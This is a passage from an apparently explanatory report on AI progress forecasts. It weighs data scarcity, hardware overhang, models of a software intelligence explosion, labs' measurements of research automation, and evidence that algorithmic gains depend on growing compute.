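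Better algorithms could also make the supply of text last longer. Understanding AI compares a language model to a student who has to read thousands of documents on a topic before starting to understand it. A model that learned as much from a few documents would have plenty of text left, so the shortage is partly due to inefficient learning methods.

### Skills that nobody has written down

For many skills, there was never much data. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that the internet holds descriptions of most work but few records of anyone doing it. A model that learns from such descriptions is like a chess program that has read a lot of commentary but never seen a game. Programming is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. Reed writes that there is "no Github for closing a Series B", meaning that no public archive like the one programmers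 have for code shows, step by step, how founders raised money from investors.

Reed argues that better sample efficiency would not help here, because even a very efficient learner can't learn from records that don't exist. He also doubts that developers can simulate the missing records. An AI company needs a way to tell whether a model has improved at a task, and automatic checks are imperfect even in programming. On SWE-bench, a test in which models fix faults in real software projects, the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. For many commercial tasks, the answer depends on what customers want, which no one knows until someone offers them the product.

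Reed concludes that AI will master most occupations only after businesses have used it in them and shared the results, though he presents much of this as a guess. His case is stronger against a sudden leap inside an isolated data centre than against human-level AI by the early 2040s, since fifteen years of commercial use could produce a great many records. If what models learn in programming and mathematics transfers to other occupations better than Reed expects, they will need fewer records from those occupations.

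### Whether software progress is really data progress

Better data may also explain much of what researchers have measured as better algorithms. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He says the core methods changed little from 2022 to 2024, while developers replaced raw web pages with material aimed at the skills they wanted. The open model Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2, an older open model, but performs vastly better, which he credits almost entirely to its data. Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply such data, each had revenue of around $1 billion a year.

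Millidge says he relies on experience in the field and has no detailed evidence. As a direct test, he proposes training an old and a new type of model on both old and new data, with the same compute, to see whether the new model type or the new data helps more.

Patel's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a small-scale experiment of this kind. He and his collaborators took a published model design and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks and worked out how much less compute the newer designs and text needed to reach the same score. Over the whole period, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain.

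Multiplying 12 by 3.7 gives 44, but when the team combined the 2025 model with the 2025 data, the gain was 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. Patel describes the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because their effects on the benchmark score are nearly additive. Measured in compute, though, they seem to overlap, or else the method misses some of the gain from combining them.

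Scale is the bigger problem. Small models have little capacity, so careful data filtering probably helps them more than it helps large ones. Patel also points out that many advances in model design keep very large training runs from breaking down rather than saving compute, and researchers cannot measure this benefit in experiments with small models.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests a more even split for one case. A recent program called nanochat matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at about a 600th of the training cost. Byrnes roughly guesses that a factor of 6 comes from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning to the hardware and 8 from better data, having chosen the numbers to multiply to 600. Without the hardware factor, data accounts for about 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

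According to Epoch AI's essay on software progress, data matters a great deal but probably doesn't explain everything. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data (training material generated by AI systems) and still found very fast progress. But the essay also notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by methods that help only at scale.

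Millidge is probably right that a large share of software progress comes from data, but his claim that most of it does rests on one small experiment and his own judgement. Even a large share matters for a forecast, because data aimed at tax law does little for surgery, while a better algorithm helps with any subject. Millidge came to expect human-level AI somewhat later, because a system that needs experts to write out examples for each skill seems to him to lack the core of human learning.

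### Ways to make more data

Synthetic data is one way around the shortage. Millidge cites the Phi series of models as evidence that carefully built training sets can improve models of a given size and training compute. Patel's experiment can't show how much such training sets can help, because most of its text collections were selected from the same crawl of the web. As he notes, filtering a fixed supply of text more and more carefully must eventually stop improving models.

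Reinforcement learning turns compute into data. The model tries a problem many times, a program picks out the correct attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those. Patel puts the number of tries at hundreds to thousands per task. The method works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, that many tries will yield about one good example, but if it succeeds once in a billion, developers will almost certainly have no correct attempts to train on. That is why they still pay experts to demonstrate each new skill, often hundreds of experts per skill by Patel's account. The method helps least with tasks that have no reliable check, such as deciding whether a business strategy is sound.

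Learning from experience would remove the need for much of this. Patel thinks AI companies are throwing away their most valuable data, which comes from models doing real work. A model that learned from each assignment could pick up unwritten skills the way people do. But this requires continual learning, so solving the data problem this way depends on solving an algorithmic problem first.

### Why a software limit can mean a late date or a sudden change

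People who agree that hardware is not the obstacle can still make opposite forecasts. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg examined the claim that human-level AI would follow within two decades of cheap brain-scale computing, and hence before 2060. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of their talk, Sandberg explains why the step from hardware to software is the doubtful one. Computer hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but AI had progressed far less.

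Sandberg suggested that research has to happen in sequence. Experiments take time, and the next one often cannot begin until the last one has produced results. He doubted that 10,000 people working for one year could beat 1,000 people working for ten. If he is right, extra money and faster chips do little to speed up research, and human-level AI could arrive very late.

By then, however, hardware would be far more powerful than the program needs. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang". Suppose that in a given year a project could afford to run one copy of a human-level program, but nobody had written the program yet. If chip performance per dollar kept growing 49% a year, the same budget would pay for about 54 copies after a ten-year delay and about 2,900 after twenty years. The project could also use the surplus to run fewer copies much faster. Salamon (2011) likewise argues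 that if software is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI may think far faster than people from the start.

Shulman and Sandberg expected a gradual transition if the software for human-level AI is easy to develop. The first such AI would arrive early, when a leading project could barely afford to run it, and further growth would have to wait for more hardware. If the software is hard to develop, they expected the AI to arrive later, with little warning, and the change to be abrupt because plenty of spare computers would be available to run it. They considered this second case more dangerous because governments and researchers would have little time to prepare.

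The reassuring half of this argument is weaker now that developers need far more compute to train a model than to run it. Assuming a nine-month training run, the chips that trained Grok 4 performed roughly 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If a human-level program needed 10^15 FLOP/s to run, those same chips could run 20,000 copies as soon as training ended. A project with barely enough compute to train its model would still have far more than it needed to run it.

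Two forum posts from 2021 show how much a forecast can depend on a single guess about the missing software. *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang* argues that the brain uses a radically different learning algorithm from today's neural networks, and that a handful of scientific papers could describe it. It predicts that computers will run the algorithm at scale within ten years of those papers being published, and that within another ten a start-up will be able to afford a system smarter than any person. (Commenters objected that this situation is usually called a "hardware overhang", and the writer agreed.) The sequel, *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2*, rejects data, hardware and programming skill as the obstacle and concludes that the missing piece is a theory of how mammal brains work. It calls the belief that this theory is short "just gut instinct", and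 says that if the belief is wrong, nobody will build superintelligence before 2121.

One commenter thought it 60% likely that the brain's algorithm is radically different but gave the ten-year schedule well under a 5% chance, reasoning that the brain's dense connections still put it beyond current chips. The overhang argument therefore needs a separate estimate of how much computing the unknown algorithm would use, because the failure of existing methods doesn't provide one.

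Byrnes gives a reason to expect a low figure. He expects a new kind of AI to replace language models, one that needs little computing and does not depend on huge collections of human examples. He also thinks researchers usually get close to the best possible efficiency soon after they find a workable approach. He estimates that learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, not counting the transformer (the network design behind modern language models) and one correction to how developers balanced model size against data. If the next approach follows the same pattern, it could go from first success to full strength quickly. Byrnes does not consider the history of language models strong evidence for this, and says he has no experience of training them.

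Sandberg found it hard to see a coherent argument for a late but smooth arrival, but Reed's comes close to being one. If AI is held back by a lack of records of how people do their jobs, spare computers are of little use, because 2,900 copies of a model would all lack the same knowledge. AI would then gain skills one occupation at a time, as businesses adopted it and the records built up. A method for learning on the job would change that, since thousands of copies could learn different occupations at once and share what they learned. Reed doubts that researchers could develop such a method in isolation, because they would need a wide range of real problems to test it on.

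## The case that software can keep improving on fixed hardware

If missing ideas limit AI, the date when software matches human cognition depends on how fast researchers find them. Sandberg doubted that hiring more people would help much, and human researchers take decades to raise and train. AI systems that can do the research would be easier to add, because they can run in as many copies as the available chips allow. A more efficient version would run in more copies on the same chips, and this larger workforce would find further improvements, which would enlarge it again without any new chips.

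In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson work out when this loop would speed up and when it would die out. They call it a software intelligence explosion if the loop speeds up on a fixed amount of hardware. Their analysis starts from a system that can do every task in AI software research. They estimate that the chips used to train a leading model in 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But the first system able to do all of this research might be slow. If it needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

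In their simplest example, one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double the program's efficiency. After two months the same hardware runs two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four copies need four and a half months. The workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so progress slows. Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1.1, and the whole infinite series adds up to eight months. (Real software would run into some physical limit first.)

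### The threshold at r = 1

Economists describe this race between a growing workforce and harder problems with a law of motion for ideas:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of software, R is research effort, and δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers rarely make twice as many discoveries. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

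With human researchers, R depends on hiring. Once AI does all the research on fixed chips, R grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers. Putting A in place of R and dividing both sides by A gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to software research. It equals the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. As software improves, its growth rate rises if r is above 1, falls toward zero if r is below 1, and stays constant if r is exactly 1, which gives steady exponential growth.

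If researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. That is 1.35 times as long at r = 0.7, and 0.85 times as long at r = 1.3. Starting both cases with a first doubling that takes 30 days gives the following times:

| Total software gain | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| 8-fold | 125 days | 90 days | 77 days |
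| 32-fold | 296 days | 150 days | 112 days |
| 1,000-fold | 4.4 years | 300 days | 162 days |
| 1,000,000-fold | 90 years | 600 days | 195 days |

At r = 1.3 the formula gives infinite software on day 203, which is impossible, so r must fall before then. For the first few months the columns are so similar that people at the time might not know which one matched their situation. Even at r = 0.7, software improves 32-fold in under ten months. Forethought very roughly compares this to a year's improvement in leading systems in 2025 from all sources, including better chips and higher spending. Even a loop that slows down could therefore bring forward a date in the 2040s, provided that the research is fully automated first.

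### Estimating r from human research

Nobody can yet observe AI doing all of the research, so Eth and Davidson estimated r from research done by people. If software efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For computer algorithms in general, they used a typical improvement of 28% a year on large problems and growth of about 7% a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates. That makes r about 4, a figure they advise taking with "an especially large grain of salt".

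Eth and Davidson's best evidence for AI comes from image recognition. Epoch AI compared efficiency in that field with the number of researchers and got a central estimate of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of program run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that test whether a logical formula can be true. Eth and Davidson then raised the figure by up to a factor of two for gains that multiply training efficiency, such as faster running and better prompting, and by up to another factor of two for abilities that older software lacked altogether. Their best guess was 1 to 4.

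Eth and Davidson cut their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware, because researchers had a growing supply of computing in all the historical data. Only the starting figures are measurements. The two increases and the final cut are judgements, and the final range includes values above and below 1. Eth and Davidson call an explosion at least "decently likely" if hardware stops growing once AI can do all the research. Their numbers are good evidence that an explosion is possible, but weaker evidence that it is likely.

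In the long run r must fall to zero, because there is a limit to what fixed hardware can do. Eth and Davidson see no reason for that limit to lie just above human ability, since humans are presumably only the first species clever enough to do science. They also expect training such a system to take far more calculation than a human brain performs as it develops, which would leave much room for more efficient learning.

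### The time each round takes

The table assumes that researchers can use an improvement as soon as they find it, but the largest training runs take months. At r = 1.3, the twenty-third doubling would take less than a day, far too little time for a training run of today's length.

Eth and Davidson answer that developers can spend part of each efficiency gain on speed. If a training run takes two months and software becomes 30 times more efficient, a developer could cut the run to 20 days and still train with ten times as much effective compute. Some improvements, such as better prompts and tools, need no new training run. They conclude that retraining would delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

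*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, treats the length of each round of improvement as a central and neglected quantity. Ord shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if that length rapidly approaches zero. This rules out the most extreme outcomes for any developer that cannot keep shortening its training runs and experiments. Its software could still improve very quickly, since Ord also points out that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date.

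### Why more copies may not be enough

In the model with a single r, enough weak researchers can substitute for a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is how much research output a unit of compute yields on tasks that AI can already do, while capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do.

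Suppose efficiency improves and capability does not. AI gets through its own tasks ever faster, and the research waits for people to do the rest. Tadepalli derives a ceiling on total research output, even with unlimited AI labour:

ceiling = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

L is the number of human researchers, and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily work on one task can stand in for work on another. At his central value of σ = 0.61, automating half the tasks can raise research output at most about 6-fold, and automating 90% at most about 370-fold. If tasks cannot stand in for each other at all (σ = 0), the ceilings fall to 2-fold and 10-fold.

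If capability improves and efficiency does not, AI can do more kinds of task, but the same amount of AI labour has to cover them all. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough, and the slower of the two limits how fast it can go.

To check the efficiency condition, Tadepalli compares how fast AI has become cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance with how fast research staff has grown. His central estimates are about 2.5-fold a year for the first and 2.4-fold for the second. Dividing the logarithm of the first by that of the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07, just above the threshold, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

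The capability condition is harder to check because no one has a list of all research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. He credits software with 46% of the growth in the horizon and compute with the rest. These figures give capability returns of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

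This second number depends on METR's tasks having the same mix of lengths as real AI research, so it may be less comfortable than it looks. METR could only use tasks it could set and grade, and the longest and vaguest parts of research are the hardest to turn into a test.

When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Capability alone was fast enough in 37%, efficiency alone in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. He warns that the 49% is the share of draws from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence on past AI development, not the probability of an explosion.

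Most of the uncertainty comes from how fast efficiency improves. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. In three of Tadepalli's four sources, the rate is roughly 2.5- to 3-fold a year. The fourth includes only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale, which are about 1.1-fold a year. With that source alone, efficiency returns would be about 0.1 and the loop would die out almost at once. Tadepalli also leaves out researchers' need for compute to run experiments, which he names as one of the biggest potential obstacles, so even his central estimates describe what AI labour could achieve if nothing else ran short.

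### How much each new model helps

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, examine the loop through researchers' productivity. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale. Doubling a model's effective compute has added about 4.5 points on that scale. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so research effort has to double for software efficiency to double again. The loop can then sustain its own acceleration only if a 4.5-point gain in capability at least doubles research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

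They have almost no direct evidence on the actual figure. As a rough check, they note that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. When the earlier model came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that using Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold. Meeting that threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

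Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because engineers were judging their own productivity and because faster engineering speeds up only part of research. But they think the return is rising, which an average over the whole period would hide. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, the recent return would be 19% a point, which would pass the threshold.

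The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate they cite has software efficiency growing 10-fold a year, the best guess in Epoch AI's essay. At that rate, with the same growth in research effort, the threshold drops to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for running coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been growing faster than threefold a year, each doubling of software efficiency takes more effort than they assumed, and the threshold rises. The calculation supports their view that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, but the inputs are too uncertain to rule out that it is.

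They add that an acceleration could be brief or narrow. Suppose training spends half its compute on a process that AI can improve and half on one that it cannot. Even if AI made the first process infinitely efficient, overall efficiency would only double, and the acceleration would then end. AI might also get much better at mathematics and optimising code, where a program can check the result, without improving much at most other work. That would be a kind of software explosion, but it would not produce a machine that matches human cognition.

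### A better bound and a faster program

AI systems have already found algorithms that people had missed. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses the company's Gemini models to write variations of a program and keeps the ones that do best in an automatic test. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve sped up one component of Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. It also found a scheduling method that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

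This is an example of the loop, since a model helped make the training of later models more efficient. The effect is small so far, because if software efficiency triples every year, it improves by 1% about every three days. The 23% improvement in the component became only 1% overall because the component accounted for a small part of the work, which illustrates the point about spurts.

The most striking discoveries of 2026 were theoretical. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The exponent describes how the work grows with matrix size. At 9/4, multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations, compared with about n^2.37 for the best earlier method. Language models spend most of their compute on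 multiplying matrices, so the saving may look enormous.

For matrices with 10,000 rows, however, lowering the exponent by 0.12 reduces the work only about threefold, and only if the two methods have the same constant factor, which the exponent leaves out. Earlier methods with exponents near 2.37 have constants so large that nobody uses them. The new method won't save any computing time until someone writes a program that uses it and beats existing ones on real chips at realistic matrix sizes. The proof also shows that no method can have an exponent below 2.25, which sets a firm limit on one kind of software progress.

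Minimum spanning trees are an even clearer case. The problem is to find the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Also in November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a paper by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song with a deterministic algorithm whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of links. The main ideas came from OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra. The best previously proven bound was larger by a slowly growing factor that never exceeds about 4 for any network a computer could store. Theorists had wanted to remove that factor for decades, but removing it makes little difference to anyone planning a network.

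These proofs are strong evidence that AI has the capability to come up with its own research ideas, but they provide little evidence about efficiency, which Tadepalli found more likely to limit the loop.

### What the laboratories measure

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of their own. Each researcher was also running more experiments, though they had more compute. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

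By October the agents needed less help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that, without intervention, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that some of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

AI agents' success rates vary widely by type of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 58% for analysis, 43% for building research infrastructure and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. That software largely determines how many AI researchers fit on a given set of chips, so agents were weakest in an area that matters a lot for the efficiency condition.

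People still supply most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

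OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its compute, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If 60% of a team with agents does as much as the full team without them, and output is proportional to staff, the agents multiply output by about 1.7. That is much less than the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported.

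The same article gives the closest thing to a measure of results, which is OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index. OpenAI's leading models have improved on it by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Agent time per researcher grew 11-fold between May and October. Progress seems to have sped up a little, but far less than agent time has grown. Much of the extra agent time is too recent to have affected finished models, so the next year's figures will be a better test.

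Anthropic measures something closer to Tadepalli's capability. Its researchers Favaro and Wright divided the company's model development into 378 kinds of task and weighted each by the staff time spent on it. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, and the company has not published the task list, so outsiders cannot check whether the remaining tasks are ones that AI will soon be able to lead.

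### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

The futurist Ramez Naam argues from current data that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. His estimate, 10–20% of the required strength, is much more pessimistic than the others. The rough numbers from Cunningham and colleagues imply about 60%. Naam expects AI to do research on its own eventually, but thinks diminishing returns will prevent runaway progress unless someone makes a major conceptual breakthrough.

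Much of Naam's case is that real research is harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. In OpenAI's data for the first seven months of 2026, agents succeeded without help on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate was 80% for tasks of about 15 minutes. From benchmark scores, Naam would have expected one of OpenAI's recent models to succeed at that rate on tasks of about four hours, and another on tasks of 11 hours. Small failure rates matter because a research project consists of many tasks. If an agent has an 86% chance of completing each task, its chance of completing ten in a row is about 22%, unless it notices its mistakes or a person corrects them. Naam also notes that in Anthropic's figures, Claude took part in or led more than 90% of the work but completed none of it autonomously.

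In November 2026, Naam added in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap was widening. Between June and October, OpenAI's real task length at 80% success grew much more slowly than forecasts and benchmark trends implied.

OpenAI's later figures partly counter his argument. By October, agents succeeded more often on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. At that lower success rate, the task length they could handle had more than doubled in seven months, though the choice of tasks may also have changed. Agents seem to have improved faster at sometimes finishing long tasks than at reliably finishing short ones. In Tadepalli's model, only the growth of the horizon matters, so a low starting point delays automation without weakening the loop. But if full automation requires reliability, Naam's measure is the better guide, and it has been growing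 slowly.

Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essay on his blog, is agnostic about the explosion and doubts that it matters much in practice. He thinks AI is improving so quickly that by 2040 it will "look godlike" with or without one. If he is right, human-level software by the early 2040s requires only that ordinary progress continue, even if r is not above 1. So far, that progress has come with a growing supply of chips.

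## The case that software gains depend on growing compute

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, described a pattern that recurred over seventy years of AI research. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helped for a while. More general methods that relied on search or learning then did better because they could use the extra computing power that had become available. If the most successful methods are those that use more compute, a developer whose compute has stopped growing should expect less improvement from them.

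Sutton argued from history without measurements, but *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) quantifies recent progress in language models. Training compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold, while the algorithms that all developers share became 7.5 times more efficient. On a logarithmic scale, compute contributed about four times as much as those algorithms. But the compute needed to reach more modest abilities fell by up to 8,000-fold, so better methods did far more for developers catching up with old models than for those building new ones.

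These figures don't show how much software would have improved if compute had stayed flat. That depends on whether a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one.

### Small gains in small models

Gundlach and colleagues tested this while trying to explain Ho and colleagues' estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They began with ablations, in which they replaced one part of a model's design with an alternative and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed level of prediction error. They ran these experiments on a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters.

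| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each processing step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A newer optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters | 1.67 |
| A newer way of tracking word order | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function, which shapes each artificial neuron's output | 1.17 |
| A different schedule for the size of the adjustments | Less than 1.05 |

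Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads text one word at a time and carries a running memory. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving in compute, but the measured saving was 7.9-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts no longer suit it. Swapping parts one at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed.

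They then added rough figures from other studies for improvements they could not test themselves. Better data might give a factor of 3, better ways of splitting text into tokens might give 1.6, and "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token, might give 2. This brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a 290-fold gap.

### Gains that grow with the training run

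To find the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and tracked how the error fell as compute (C) grew. After subtracting the part of the error that no model can remove, they got:

LSTM error = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer error = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The Transformer's error falls faster than the LSTM's as training compute grows. To match a Transformer trained on compute C, an LSTM needs compute that grows as C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's by about 2.4. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The same curves give a factor of about 77 when extended to the larger training runs of 2017, the year Google researchers introduced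 the Transformer.

Changing how developers split compute between model size and training data also brings a benefit that grows with scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Under their rule, ten times more compute means about 5.4 times more parameters but only 1.9 times more training data. The Chinchilla study later found that developers should increase both about equally. The two rules give similar results in runs of the size that Kaplan's team tested, but the gap widens as the runs get larger.

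At the compute levels of 2023, the reconstruction looks like this:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Improvements that help equally at any scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

Two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues can account for. The estimated 22,000-fold gain is still 6.5 times their total.

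The 88% may be too low, because Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture of experts as equally useful at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies of the technique. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. The estimates differ in size, but both studies find that the gain grows with compute.

A developer with little compute would have seen much less progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that with 10^16 FLOP, the total gain in software efficiency might be only 20-fold, while Moore's law gives about 32-fold over ten years. Software efficiency may therefore have grown faster than chip performance only for developers who could afford large training runs.

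### Why the measured rate depends on the starting point

When an efficiency gain grows with scale, researchers can measure rapid software progress even when nobody invents anything. Suppose a developer trains a Transformer with mixture of experts every year, quadrupling the compute each time and changing nothing else. The efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because each larger run widens the gap between the two designs. If mixture of experts doubles efficiency at every scale, the gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of 2, so measured progress after the first year is zero.

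Both measurements are correct, but forecasting software progress after compute stops growing requires the comparison with current methods. A rate measured from a much older model can overstate that progress. Some estimates also assume that software gains don't depend on compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, treats a better algorithm as adding the same amount of ability at every level of compute, and leaves the alternative to future work.

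In its notes, Forethought uses totals from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper to estimate what this could mean for a freeze in compute. Efficiency improved 21,400-fold as compute grew between 2017 and 2025. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP throughout, it would have improved 155-fold, and the doubling time would have been about 13 months instead of about 7. Even this slower rate overstates progress in the later years, since nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the Transformer.

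### Five orders of magnitude of extrapolation

The argument's weak point is that it extrapolates far beyond its experiments. The LSTM runs used at most about 10^17 FLOP, while the reconstruction for 2023 assumes 1.3 × 10^22, about five orders of magnitude more. Epoch AI's essay on software progress calls such a long extrapolation heroic and notes that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale.

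Gundlach and colleagues found that if the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than they measured, with the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold. In every case, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain. The researchers also warn that few people have studied how best to train large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The finding that scale matters is therefore much more secure than the 3,360-fold estimate.

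There is also evidence that some progress did not need larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs explains none of this. Byrnes guessed that cheaper hardware accounted for a factor of 6 in a similar comparison. Dividing by 6 leaves a gain of more than 100-fold over seven years, or nearly a doubling every year, at a fixed and now modest level of ability. Some of this gain probably came from better data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. Better data might help the largest models less, though. In a study cited in Forethought's notes, filtering training data helped less as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all.

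So a freeze on compute would probably slow software progress a good deal without stopping it. Past progress is a poor guide to the size of the slowdown, because most of the scale-dependent gain comes from one invention, and nobody knows when another with as large an effect will arrive.

### Whether researchers need large experiments

Researchers also need compute to find new methods, because they have to run experiments to learn which ideas work. A shortage of compute for these experiments could hold back progress even if every improvement worked equally well at all scales.

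Small trials can mislead researchers about how well an idea will work in large models. Epoch AI's essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". An idea can also look weak in small models and prove useful in large ones. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, a memory-saving method from 2019. It seemed to offer little because researchers tested it mainly on small models, for which memory was not a problem, but it became important once models were much larger.

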